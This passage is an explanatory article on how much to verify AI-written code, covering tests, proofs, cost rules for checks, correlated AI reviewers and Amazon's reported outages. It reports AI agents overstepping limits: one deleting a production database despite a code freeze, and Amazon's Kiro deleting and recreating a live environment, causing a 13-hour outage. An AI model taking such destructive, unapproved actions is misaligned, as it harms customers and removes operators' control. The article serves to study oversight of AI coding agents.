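# How much to verify AI-written code changes: heavy gates, light loops, tests and proofs

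## What gates, tests and proofs each establish

Software verification means finding out whether a program does what people want. Most teams verify one change at a time. A change (a pull request on GitHub, a diff at Meta) is a unit of code that someone submits for inclusion in a codebase. Before it reaches users, it usually has to pass gates, which are checks that can block it, such as a compiler, a test suite or a colleague's review. When people wrote nearly all the code, reviewers could more or less keep up.

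AI agents have upset that balance because they can produce changes faster than anyone can read them. An agent here is a program built around a language model that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the output as "plausible by construction" but not correct by construction. The code compiles, reads well and often passes a few tests while still containing errors. A team can put every such change through heavy gates, or it can let the agent work in a light loop, where it edits, runs quick automatic checks and retries without human approval of each step. The choice depends partly on how much time and effort each check takes, and partly on what passing it establishes, which is often less than people assume.

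### One change, from edit to production

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, a single-author preprint on checking AI-written work, gave three language models the task of writing a function that calculates what an online shop's customer pays, given the subtotal, a coupon and whether the customer is a member. The task is a good example because two of its seven rules cannot both hold. Shipping costs $4.99 and is free from $50, but adding items to the cart must never lower the amount charged. A customer with $49.99 of goods pays $54.98 including shipping. Adding a one-cent item makes shipping free and lowers the bill to $50.00.

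In a light loop, the agent writes the function, writes tests for it, repairs whatever fails and stops when everything passes. Shashank's three models worked this way and finished with between 134 and 745 passing tests each. All three programs broke a rule, which the contradiction made unavoidable, so the result doesn't measure how often agents get ordinary requests wrong. All three models mentioned the conflict in their replies, but each resolved it differently and wrote tests that matched its own resolution. When Shashank ran the suites against the other models' code, as many as 212 of 745 tests failed. A clean run shows that the code matches the agent's interpretation of the request, but the loop doesn't check that interpretation against anyone else's.

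The first gate for this change is the compiler, which translates the source into a form that a machine can run. It rejects misspelled names, missing arguments and, in strictly typed languages, text where a number belongs. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and flag patterns that tend to go wrong, such as a value that may be empty at the point of use or a database query assembled from raw user input. These checks are quick and cover branches that no test reaches. But they don't check the shipping rules, so a function that charges $499 instead of $4.99 still compiles. Static analysis tools also raise false alarms on sound code because they work from an approximation of what the program might do.

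Then the test suite runs. The most important tests at this gate are usually the old ones, written before this change by someone with no stake in it. They catch breakage elsewhere, such as in the refund page that relied on the previous rounding.

In AI review, a separate model instance reads the change and comments on it; in adversarial review, it is told to look for reasons the change is wrong. It can catch problems that static analysers have no patterns for, such as a forgotten case or a mismatch between the ticket and the code. Its approval is harder to interpret. In a preprint, Shashank had an AI judge mark three AI-written marketing emails against a checklist. The judge passed all 33 items, although the instructions, read literally, contradicted each other and no email could have met them. Shashank concedes that the judge's looser reading was defensible. A second model may also share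 the first one's misreadings. In nine further coding tasks, each with its own planted contradiction, all three models tested resolved the contradiction the same way every time. All three were Anthropic's Claude models, and a reviewer from another maker might have been more independent.

A human reviewer can decide that the shop should not make this change at all, or can ask whoever wrote the rules which one takes precedence at $50. People seem much worse at judging whether code is correct just by reading it. Lahiri reports a small controlled study in which 15 professional developers, working unaided, judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time. With a tool called TiCoder, the figure rose to 84%. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the developer a concrete case to accept or reject, such as whether the elements shared by [1,2,2]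 and [2,2,3] should come out as [2,2]. A study of 15 people on benchmark problems can't establish a general rate, but the direction is believable because a question about one case is easier to answer than a question about forty lines of code.

After approval, the team merges the change and releases it, ideally by staged rollout, first to a small share of users or machines and then to more. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running large services, explains that this stage catches defects that tests miss because test environments never quite match production and some defects show up only under real traffic. In the chapter's example, a release that fails 20% of the requests it handles makes 20% of all requests fail if it goes to everyone, but only 1% if it gets 5% of traffic. The defect has still escaped, meaning it passed every gate and reached users, but the staged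 rollout has reduced its blast radius, the number of users, systems or records it can harm before someone stops it.

Stopping a bad release depends on monitoring. Google recommends comparing the new version's error codes and response times with the old version's, because a 1% overall error rate barely shows on a chart of total traffic. Performance defects mostly appear under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour may miss them. Neither measure catches a wrong shipping price, because the checkout still returns a normal success code in a normal time while customers pay the wrong amount. Unless someone is already tracking shipping income per order, the team first learns of the error when a customer complains.

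The last resort is to revert the change, which means undoing it after the merge. This can be quick for a small, self-contained change, but it restores only the code. The shop still owes refunds to everyone it overcharged before the revert.

Most of the evidence on how much the late stages save comes from companies' own accounts. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by the navigation app Waze that such trial releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Davidovich works at Waze and Chamley at Google Cloud, so neither is disinterested. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen write that the food-delivery kitchen company CloudKitchens puts over 80% of its service releases through such a trial. They recommend the practice as a light mechanism as AI writes more of the code.

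A rollout protects only against the changes that go through it. The network company Cloudflare had two large outages in late 2025. Both followed configuration changes that spread across its whole network almost at once, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026). The first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second hit roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare later announced that it had finished the work that would have avoided both outages, and it listed safer configuration changes first.

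### What a test needs

A test feeds an input to a program and then decides whether the output is right. Whatever makes that decision is called the test oracle. A machine can easily generate millions of inputs, but deciding whether each output is right is hard. Testers call this the oracle problem.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, explains test oracles with a small leap-year function. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. Suppose an agent omits the exception and writes a function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. Which oracles would catch the mistake?

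An expected output exposes a leap-year function's error on 1900 if someone thought of that year, knew the answer and wrote down that it should give "false". A reference implementation also exposes the error. In differential testing, the tester runs the new function and an established calendar library on the same years and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. Nobody has to know the answers in advance, but the tester needs a second implementation, which should not share the first one's mistakes. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference above a consensus among several versions that one model wrote. An earlier release of the same program can also serve as the reference, as in regression testing. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), a paper from Meta, points out that new features have no earlier behaviour to compare against. New features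 are a large part of what people ask agents to write.

A stated property rules out only the errors that violate it. For example, "every leap year divides by 4" and "a year and the year 400 years later get the same answer" are both true, and the faulty function satisfies both on every input. The great advantage of properties is that they apply to inputs whose right answer nobody has worked out. The most general property is that the program should not crash. Checking it requires no specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) and scales to enormous numbers of inputs. But it misses any wrong answer the program returns without crashing, a limit that *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes for crash-seeking tools in general.

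That leaves human judgement, which is slow, and people don't always agree. The shop's rule charges shipping on "an order under $50". Two of Shashank's models applied the limit to the total after discounts, and the third applied it to the total before. Two employees of the shop could easily disagree in the same way. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues more generally that the usual assumption of a single true oracle for a system is unreasonable, because engineers may differ on what behaviour is correct.

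Language models now write oracles and also act as them. Mughal and Bilal argue that we should ask what one would cite to defend any such verdict. A written requirement can serve as that defence, whereas a model that judges from what it absorbed in training can be wrong with no outward sign. Just over half of the 83 studies in their review use no specification to reach verdicts. In 17 of them, the authority is the existing code or its tests, so the oracle can catch later breakage but accepts any bug already present. Weak or missing assertions appear as a problem in 38 studies and assertions that reject correct behaviour in 11, though the review warns that these reports may not reflect real frequencies. Mutation analysis directly checks whether an oracle is too lax by planting faults in the program and counting how many the tests catch, but only 13 of the 83 studies used it to check their oracles.

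### What a run of passes shows

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs, helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing without a finding was enough. Individual researchers decided this, mostly from experience.

If *n* inputs drawn independently at random all pass, the program's failure rate on that distribution of inputs is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Three hundred passing random tests therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, while showing that it is below one in a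 million takes three million.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% usually means that software with a failure rate worse than the bound would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the program being tested meets the bound. To get that probability, an assessor has to start with a belief about how reliable such programs tend to be and update it using the test results.

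The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the inputs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that, for a claim about real use, each test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in operation. Suppose the checkout function fails only when the subtotal is exactly $50.00. A tester who draws 3,000 subtotals uniformly at random from the 100,000 whole-cent amounts up to $1,000 will see no failure about 97 times in 100. The 0.1% bound is true for subtotals drawn this way. It doesn't apply to real customers, because they add items to reach the $50 free-shipping threshold and their failure rate could be many times higher.

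By the same reasoning, the 745 passing tests in Shashank's largest suite don't put an upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing three by 745 gives 0.4%, but that calculation requires a random sample, and a model chose these inputs deliberately. Chosen tests may well be better at finding bugs, since a good tester tries boundary values such as $49.99 and $50.00.

Independence matters as much as the distribution. Failures can cluster, for instance when one bad state makes a whole series of requests fail. Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of *n* clean tests is then (1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*p*/(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹. If λ equals *p*, the tests are independent and the chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If λ equals 1, it is 1 − *p*, whatever *n* is, so a thousand clean tests provide no more evidence than one, and a program with a 10% failure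 rate passes them all 90% of the time. Few real systems are that extreme, but a test suite that always starts from the same prepared database comes closer to this case.

An older and broader objection is that testing supports no conclusions about untested inputs. Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who contrasted software with bridges in 1992. A bridge behaves continuously, so engineers can load a few critical points and infer the rest, whereas a program may do something entirely different on the next input. This objection is strong against extrapolating from hand-picked cases but much weaker against random sampling, which, asBöhme replies, doesn't assume that neighbouring inputs behave alike. Böhme also borrows a method from ecology, where field workers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The number of program behaviours that appeared exactly once in *n* test inputs,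 divided by *n*, estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour. If no error has appeared, this figure is also an estimated ceiling on the chance that the next input exposes one.

All these figures apply only to failures that the oracle recognises. A fuzzer that watches for memory errors gives no evidence about whether a user can read someone else's invoices, even if it runs for a year. Drug trials, where the 3/*n* rule is also used, have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no reported harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

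### What a proof shows

A proof of correctness is a machine-checked argument that code meets its specification on every input the specification covers. In verification languages such as Dafny or Verus, the programmer writes conditions that must hold before and after a function runs. A tool turns the code and conditions into a logical formula stating that some input breaks the conditions, and a solver tries to show that no such input exists. If it succeeds, the result doesn't rely on sampled inputs, so the input distribution and the 3/*n* bound no longer matter.

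Proofs can catch errors that even very heavy testing misses. For eight of the coding tasks, Shashank ran each program on a large bounded set of inputs, up to 3.6 million calls, and then attempted proofs for all inputs. Of the 1,535 requirement checks that passed on the bounded sets, 1,517 were proved in full, 11 held only up to a bounded number of calls, and seven failed. In one failure, a program that masks card numbers accepted superscript digits as digits, which testing had missed because none of the program's 131,613 test strings contained a superscript.

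But a proof shows only that code meets its specification, so useless code can pass if the specification is incomplete. For example, the specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers might require only that no element of the output be larger than the one after it. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list provably meets that specification for every possible input, because an empty list has no elements out of order.

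A specification for a sorting program must require that the output be in order and that each value occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. If it requires only that the output be in order and that everything in it also occur in the input, a program that always returns the empty list passes. Also requiring that everything in the input occur in the output rules out that program, but one that turns [3,1,3] into [1,3] still passes, because both lists contain a 1 and a 3. Even the full specification sets no limit on running time, and for a list of customer records sorted by name it does not determine the order of two customers called Smith.

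Specialists make this mistake too. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", although the empty list satisfies it. An automatic check exposed the gap by corrupting a known correct output and testing whether the specification still accepted it, a method simple enough to use by hand. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. The sorting specification above was sound but badly incomplete.

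A proof also depends on the rest of the trusted base, which is everything besides the specification that the proof assumes and does not check. This includes the compiler that turns the proved source into machine code, the runtime and hardware, the proof tool itself, and any assumption about what callers will supply. Shashank lists eight ways a proof can certify a requirement falsely. For example, a property may hold only because the situation it describes never arises, an assumption may exclude things the program really does, the requirements may contradict one another, or the solver may be wrong. A machine can check for seven of the eight. The other is a formal statement that means something different from the request, and a person has to look at an example to decide whether the two match.

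That exception matters most when AI writes the specifications. On four hardware designs with planted defects, Shashank found that 44 of 98 AI-written formal statements matched the intended requirement, and that accepting them as written certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as met. A proof does little to catch such mismatches, as a gift-card task shows. The request capped balances at $500 and added a $5 bonus to large loads, but didn't make clear whether the bonus counted when checking a load against the cap. Two AI instances, working separately, both counted it in their formal versions, against the literal reading. The solver then proved all three models' code correct for every input under that misreading.

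### Tests, runtime checks and proofs side by side

A runtime check stays in the running program, evaluates a condition on each real call, and raises an error or logs a warning if the condition fails. It falls between testing, which happens before release, and proof, which covers all inputs. Lahiri treats tests, runtime checks and proofs as ways of enforcing a specification and distinguishes them by the inputs they cover.

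| | Inputs covered | What someone must write first | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The finite set that somebody ran | Inputs, and an oracle to judge the outputs | Every other input, and any fault the oracle does not recognise |
| Runtime checks | Each input that arrives in production, as it arrives | A condition the program can evaluate on the spot | Inputs yet to arrive, and wrong results that satisfy the condition |
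| Proofs | Every input the specification covers | A formal specification, often with extra hints for the solver | Whether the specification matches the intent, and the whole trusted base |

The same condition can often serve as an oracle for random tests, a runtime check and part of the specification for a proof. For a sorting function, one such condition is that each value occurs as often in the output as in the input, which is half of the specification. Checking it at runtime slows every call and detects a fault only after a user's request has begun, so someone must also decide what the program should do then. Lahiri reports that conditions of this kind, written by language models from natural-language descriptions, caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real defects from large Java projects.

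Some requirements can be checked by one method but not another. The shop's rule that adding items must never lower the charge relates two carts, so a runtime check of a single purchase cannot evaluate it. A test can, if someone thinks to compare a $49.99 cart with a $50.00 one. A solver can search over pairs of carts without needing a program. Shashank's tool found the clash between the two shipping rules in 17 to 65 seconds, using only the formal rules. It returned the two carts, and the shop then had to decide which rule should give way.

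## When one more check is worth its cost

A team pays to check each change, but gains only when the check catches a defect. Let p be the chance that a change carries a defect, and L the loss the team avoids by catching the defect now. L excludes the work of fixing the code, which someone has to do either way. Without the check, the team expects to lose p·L per change.

With the check, the team pays c to run it, which includes the cost of waiting for the result. There is also a chance q of a false alarm, which costs r because someone has to investigate sound code. The check catches a share d of the defects, so the team still loses (1 − d)·p·L to the ones it misses. Comparing the two totals, the check pays when

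p·d·L > c + q·r.

In a made-up example, 2% of changes carry a defect, the check catches half of those defects, and c + q·r is $50. Then p·d is 1%, and the check breaks even at L = $5,000. If a typical defect costs $1,000, the check saves $10 a change, which doesn't justify spending $50, but it saves $10,000 a change if a defect costs $1 million.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured most of these quantities for AI reviewers. It used 90 changes to the web framework Django that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests attached. All 90 passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort cost about $0.09 a review, caught 53% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the sound ones. In a much larger set of passing changes to Django, about 17% failed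 the stricter tests.

Suppose also that each false alarm costs $25 in developer time, which is a guess. The expected cost per change is then $0.09 for the review and $1.19 for false alarms, so the review is worth its cost if a wrong change would cost more than about $15. Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort cost under a cent per review, a twelfth as much as Opus, and caught almost as many wrong changes. But it rejected four sound changes where Opus rejected two, which raises its break-even to $29, twice as high. Four against two is too small a difference to rank the models, but the price of a review matters much less here than how often it rejects good code.

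The rule also applies to each increase in checking effort. Raising Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong changes at $0.41 each, and raising it from medium to high caught one more for $2.30. But most of the changes in that sample were wrong. If only 2% were wrong, each extra catch would cost about $13 at the first step and about $70 at the second.

All these figures depend on the stricter standard being fair. Shen and colleagues used an AI model to compare the tests with the bug reports. It flagged 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong as cases where the report may not require what the failing test checks. If those changes are sound, p is well below 17% and some of the reviewer's misses were correct approvals. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which uses an AI reviewer as a gate in its product.

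### Testing changes in batches

Some checks take about the same time however many changes they cover. A test suite that takes an hour on one change also takes about an hour on a build containing a hundred. Human review takes longer with each added change because someone has to read it.

With L = $1,000, the invented $50 check loses $40 on every change it tests alone. If the team instead tests 100 changes together in one build, about two of them will carry a defect, and the check should catch one. To find the defective change, the team can bisect, which means testing half the batch, keeping whichever half contains the failure and halving again. Getting from 100 changes to one takes about seven reruns. The eight runs cost $400 in total, or $4 a change, which is less than the benefit of $10 a change.

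Larger batches contain more defects to track down, so beyond some size they raise the cost per change. For a batch of n changes, that cost is roughly c·(1/n + p·d·log₂ n), which is lowest when n is about 0.69/(p·d). The best size is about 70 with these numbers and about 14 if 10% of changes carry a defect, so risky changes belong in smaller batches.

Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026), in *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, tried this on the history of Mozilla's Firefox browser, where fewer than 1% of changes slow the program down. A model scored each change for risk, and the scheduler tested high-risk changes sooner and in smaller batches. In simulation, this needed 32.4% fewer test runs than a baseline modelled on Mozilla's current practice, which already uses batches, and saved an estimated $491,000 out of $1.56 million a year. The risk model was not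 very good, scoring 0.694 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and its final test set held only 15 real regressions. Even a rough guess at p seems useful for scheduling.

Batching also causes delays. For the SAP HANA database, a single step of the search for the faulty change in a batch can take several hours, according to *Fonte* (2022). Other developers may meanwhile build on that change, which raises L. A false alarm also holds up the whole batch, so r grows with n.

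### What a second check adds

If two checks each catch half of all defects and their misses are independent, together they miss 25%. If the second catches only a tenth of what the first missed, together they miss 45%, which is barely better than the 50% the first check misses alone.

The cost rule handles this as long as p and d describe the remaining defects. After the first check, about 1% of changes still carry a defect. If a second check costs $50 and catches half of those defects, it breaks even at L = $10,000. If it catches a tenth of them, it breaks even at $50,000. In both cases, the check catches 50% of defects when run alone, so a team that looks only at that rate would miss the difference.

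Code authors and checkers tend to fail on the same tasks because some tasks are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the chance that a defect escapes as the code author's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two. For example, suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The code author errs on 1% of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones, and the checker misses 20% of errors on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones. Multiplying the averages, 2% and 50%, suggests that 1% of changes will contain an escaped defect. The true figure is 1.3%, because the code author makes most errors on the hard tasks, where the checker also misses more of them.

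Ghanem argues that this overlap should be larger when one model writes the code and the same model, or a close relative, checks it, because the checker is less likely to flag flawed patterns that it also tends to write. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by planting defects from an unrelated source and comparing how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the code-writing model's own defects. A team could run that comparison on its own reviewer.

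There is good evidence that programs written separately fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently, and the programs failed together far more often than chance predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several makers.

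Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, cutting average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. So correlated checks can be worth adding, though they help less than the independence calculation suggests.

### Reviewers that share the author's errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to measuring the 25% and 45% cases for AI review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples, which were code, tutorials or presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors. Another fresh session found 8 of the remaining 94 (9%), while GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 29 of them (31%). GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors by itself, so it would have found about 40 of the 94 if the two models' misses were independent.

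On these numbers, a second review from the same model adds almost nothing, while one from another developer's model adds about three-quarters of what a fully independent review would. The difference is probably less clear-cut than that. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer. On the code alone, the original model did better than any outside reviewer on a score that combines errors found with false alarms. The study is also a single-author preprint that used an automatic matcher to decide which errors a review had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

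Using a reviewer model from another company may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on which of two answers was better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges built on small open models had ρ = 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These were general preference questions, and the figures for code review could differ. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that errors are more correlated among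 accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem comes from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work, as people often suggest. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own SWE-bench changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models. But much of the apparent favouritism may be a preference for a certain style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. Haiku preferred documented code, and its own was documented. With all the code rewritten in one style, no significant self-preference remained. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) surveys the literature and likewise calls the effect real but small and uneven.

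Hiding who wrote the code from the reviewer takes little effort and should remove most of whatever bias there is, but it won't catch cases where the writer and reviewer misread the request in the same way.

The same problem affects tests, as the shipping example showed. According to *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), faults in AI-written code reappear in the tests the model writes afterwards. Better models don't seem to avoid it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), the models that wrote the most useful tests when shown correct code also wrote the most misguided tests when shown buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90.

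AI-written tests can still be useful. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that they caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs when the model had relevant context from the project, while general-purpose tests written by people caught 17%. The obvious precaution is to have a model that hasn't seen the code write the tests from the request. Compilers, static analysers and fuzzers are even more independent because they don't come from a language model, but they catch only certain kinds of fault.

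### Which check goes first

When a change must pass two checks, their order affects the total cost, because a change that fails the first check never reaches the second. The order doesn't affect which defects get through. Suppose an automatic test costs $0.10 and rejects 20% of changes, while a human review costs $40 and rejects 10%. Running the test first costs $0.10 + 0.8 × $40 = $32.10 per change, while running the review first costs $40 + 0.9 × $0.10 = $40.09.

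In general, the check with the lower cost per rejection should go first. Cost per rejection is the check's cost divided by the share of changes it rejects, which comes to $0.50 for the test and $400 for the review. This calculation assumes that most rejections are justified. A cheap check that rejects a lot of sound work also scores well, so false alarms have to count towards its cost.

A cheap check can also decide whether an expensive one runs. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to score each step that a coding agent proposes. The agent generates alternatives only when the score is low, and the small model then chooses among them. This happened on 3.4% of steps, raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, and cost 9% more. More strikingly, having the agent's own large model compare alternatives at every step cost 3.35 times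 the baseline and brought no improvement. The gain from selective checking is only a little larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the costs leave out running the small model.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes Meta's RADAR system, which arranges its checks in a similar funnel and includes a measured risk score for each diff.

### How rollouts and reverts change the sum

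A team can also reduce the damage each defect does instead of catching more defects before release. Suppose a defect would cost $15,000 if it reached every user, and the cost is proportional to the number of users exposed. Releasing the change to 5% of users first limits the loss to $750, if monitoring detects the defect before the rollout expands. If monitoring detects four out of five such defects in time, the expected loss per defect is 0.8 × $750 + 0.2 × $15,000 = $3,600.

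Before the rollout was added, the hypothetical $50 check saved $150 a change. Now it saves $36, less than it costs. This drop is the best argument for letting agents work in a light loop on code that a team can easily roll back. The next dollar is better spent on monitoring than on shrinking the trial group. Halving the trial group to 2.5% of users lowers the expected loss by $300, while improving monitoring so that it spots nine in ten defects lowers it by $1,425.

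Easy reverts work the same way, by shortening the time users are exposed to a bad change, but they help only when the damage is limited to the code. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem recounts, an AI agent deleted a live production database even though its user had declared a code freeze. The data was restored from a snapshot. The company behind the agent then separated development data from production data, improved rollback and added a planning-only mode.

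Ghanem therefore makes reversibility one of the criteria for how much an agent may do alone. A responsible person approves in advance a class of actions that can all be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate, and the agent takes those at full speed. Any other action needs approval first. For example, a software team might let an agent change a page's layout freely but have a person approve any step that deletes stored records.

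### When reviewers run out of hours

The rule so far treats c as fixed. For human review, c depends on what other changes are waiting, because an hour spent reviewing one change delays the others by an hour.

When reviewer hours are fixed, the reviews that save the most per hour should come first, even if others also pass the rule. A 15-minute review that saves $100 passes, because it costs $25 if the reviewer costs $100 an hour. But it saves only $400 per hour of review, so a two-hour review that saves $2,000, or $1,000 an hour, should come before it. A team that reviews changes in order of arrival, or does the quick ones first, can spend its best reviewers' time on less valuable reviews even if every review passes the rule.

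*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that this squeeze will get worse. It argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so checking some tasks will become uneconomic even where it is technically possible. In the terms used here, c will exceed p·d·L for those tasks.

A team may be better off dropping those changes than shipping them unchecked. The rule only compares checking a change with releasing it unchecked. Suppose a change is worth $500 and has a 2% chance of a defect that would cost $1 million, and a $12,000 check would catch half of such defects. The check fails the rule because it would save only $10,000 on average. But releasing the change unchecked has an expected loss of $20,000, far more than the change is worth, so the team should drop it. Dropping a change is often a good choice when code is nearly free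 to produce.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view of the squeeze. It argues that AI reviewers now catch so much that an additional human review is no longer worth the time, given that human review takes 10–15% of developers' hours at large organisations. That amounts to claiming that d for a human reviewer, measured on what the AI missed, is close to zero. This may be true, but the figures above don't support it yet. Every reviewer setting that Shen and colleagues tried accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes, by their strict standard, but they didn't test whether people would have caught the ones that were missed. The paper also calls AI reviews deterministic, but three sessions of one model in Song's experiment found 56, 37 and 29 errors in the same material.

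### Where the rule breaks down

The most common difficulty is that nobody knows p. It varies with the author, the task and the size of the change, and a new model can change it suddenly. A team can instead calculate the value of p at which the check breaks even, (c + q·r)/(d·L). With the invented $50 check and a possible loss of $1 million, that is one in 10,000. A team can suspect that its agent errs more often than that without knowing p precisely. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 comparable changes without a defect, by the 3/n bound.

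The catch rate d is also unstable, because it falls as changes grow. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models partial checks of AI-written documents. If a document gets longer and the amount of checking stays the same, a pass is weaker evidence about the whole. The same should hold for a reviewer who gives every change 20 minutes, whether it has 50 lines or 5,000.

Rare, very large losses cause a different problem, because a team's recent defects may not include one. Suppose 99% of defects cost $1,000 and 1% cost $1 million. The average is $10,990, so the $50 check saves about $110 a change and is worth having. But a team that looks back over its last 50 defects has a 60% chance of finding none that cost $1 million. It would then estimate L at $1,000 and drop the check, and it would see no evidence of the mistake until a million-dollar defect occurred.

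Even a correct average can also be the wrong basis for deciding how much to check. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but a company worth $100 million can survive only the $1,000 loss. For losses as large as $1 billion, it makes more sense to set a maximum probability and require enough checks to stay within it.

Some harm also has no sensible price. A team can refund an overcharged customer, but it cannot make leaked medical records private again. The patients had no say in how much to spend on checking, and a company that counts only its own fines and lost sales in L will spend too little. For changes that could do this kind of damage, the decision to check shouldn't depend on whether p·d·L exceeds $50.

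## Amazon's outages and the senior sign-off reported to follow

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon had several outages that news reports linked to AI coding tools. The reports also said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing such a requirement. Most of the public information comes from leaked documents, anonymous employees and the company's own statements, so parts of the story remain uncertain. It is still detailed enough to ask whether such a requirement would have prevented the outages.

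### The Kiro incident

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells to customers. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to Cost Explorer, a live system that customers use to track their cloud spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder reports that the outage affected one of two AWS regions in mainland China.

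Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer operating them. They also said that the changes didn't need approval from a second person, although changes normally do. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters. In a public reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer's account more permissions than it should have had. The company said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

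Both accounts involve an engineer with overly broad permissions, and Amazon's reply doesn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. They disagree about whether to call AI a cause. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same outage, and the permissions would have allowed that. But an engineer who has to type a deletion command has a chance to reconsider, and an agent acting without approval removes that chance. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) holds the engineer responsible for setting up guardrails, but adds that agents can cause damage in ways developers don't expect until it happens.

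The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing where it happened.

### The retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the failure was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a single week.

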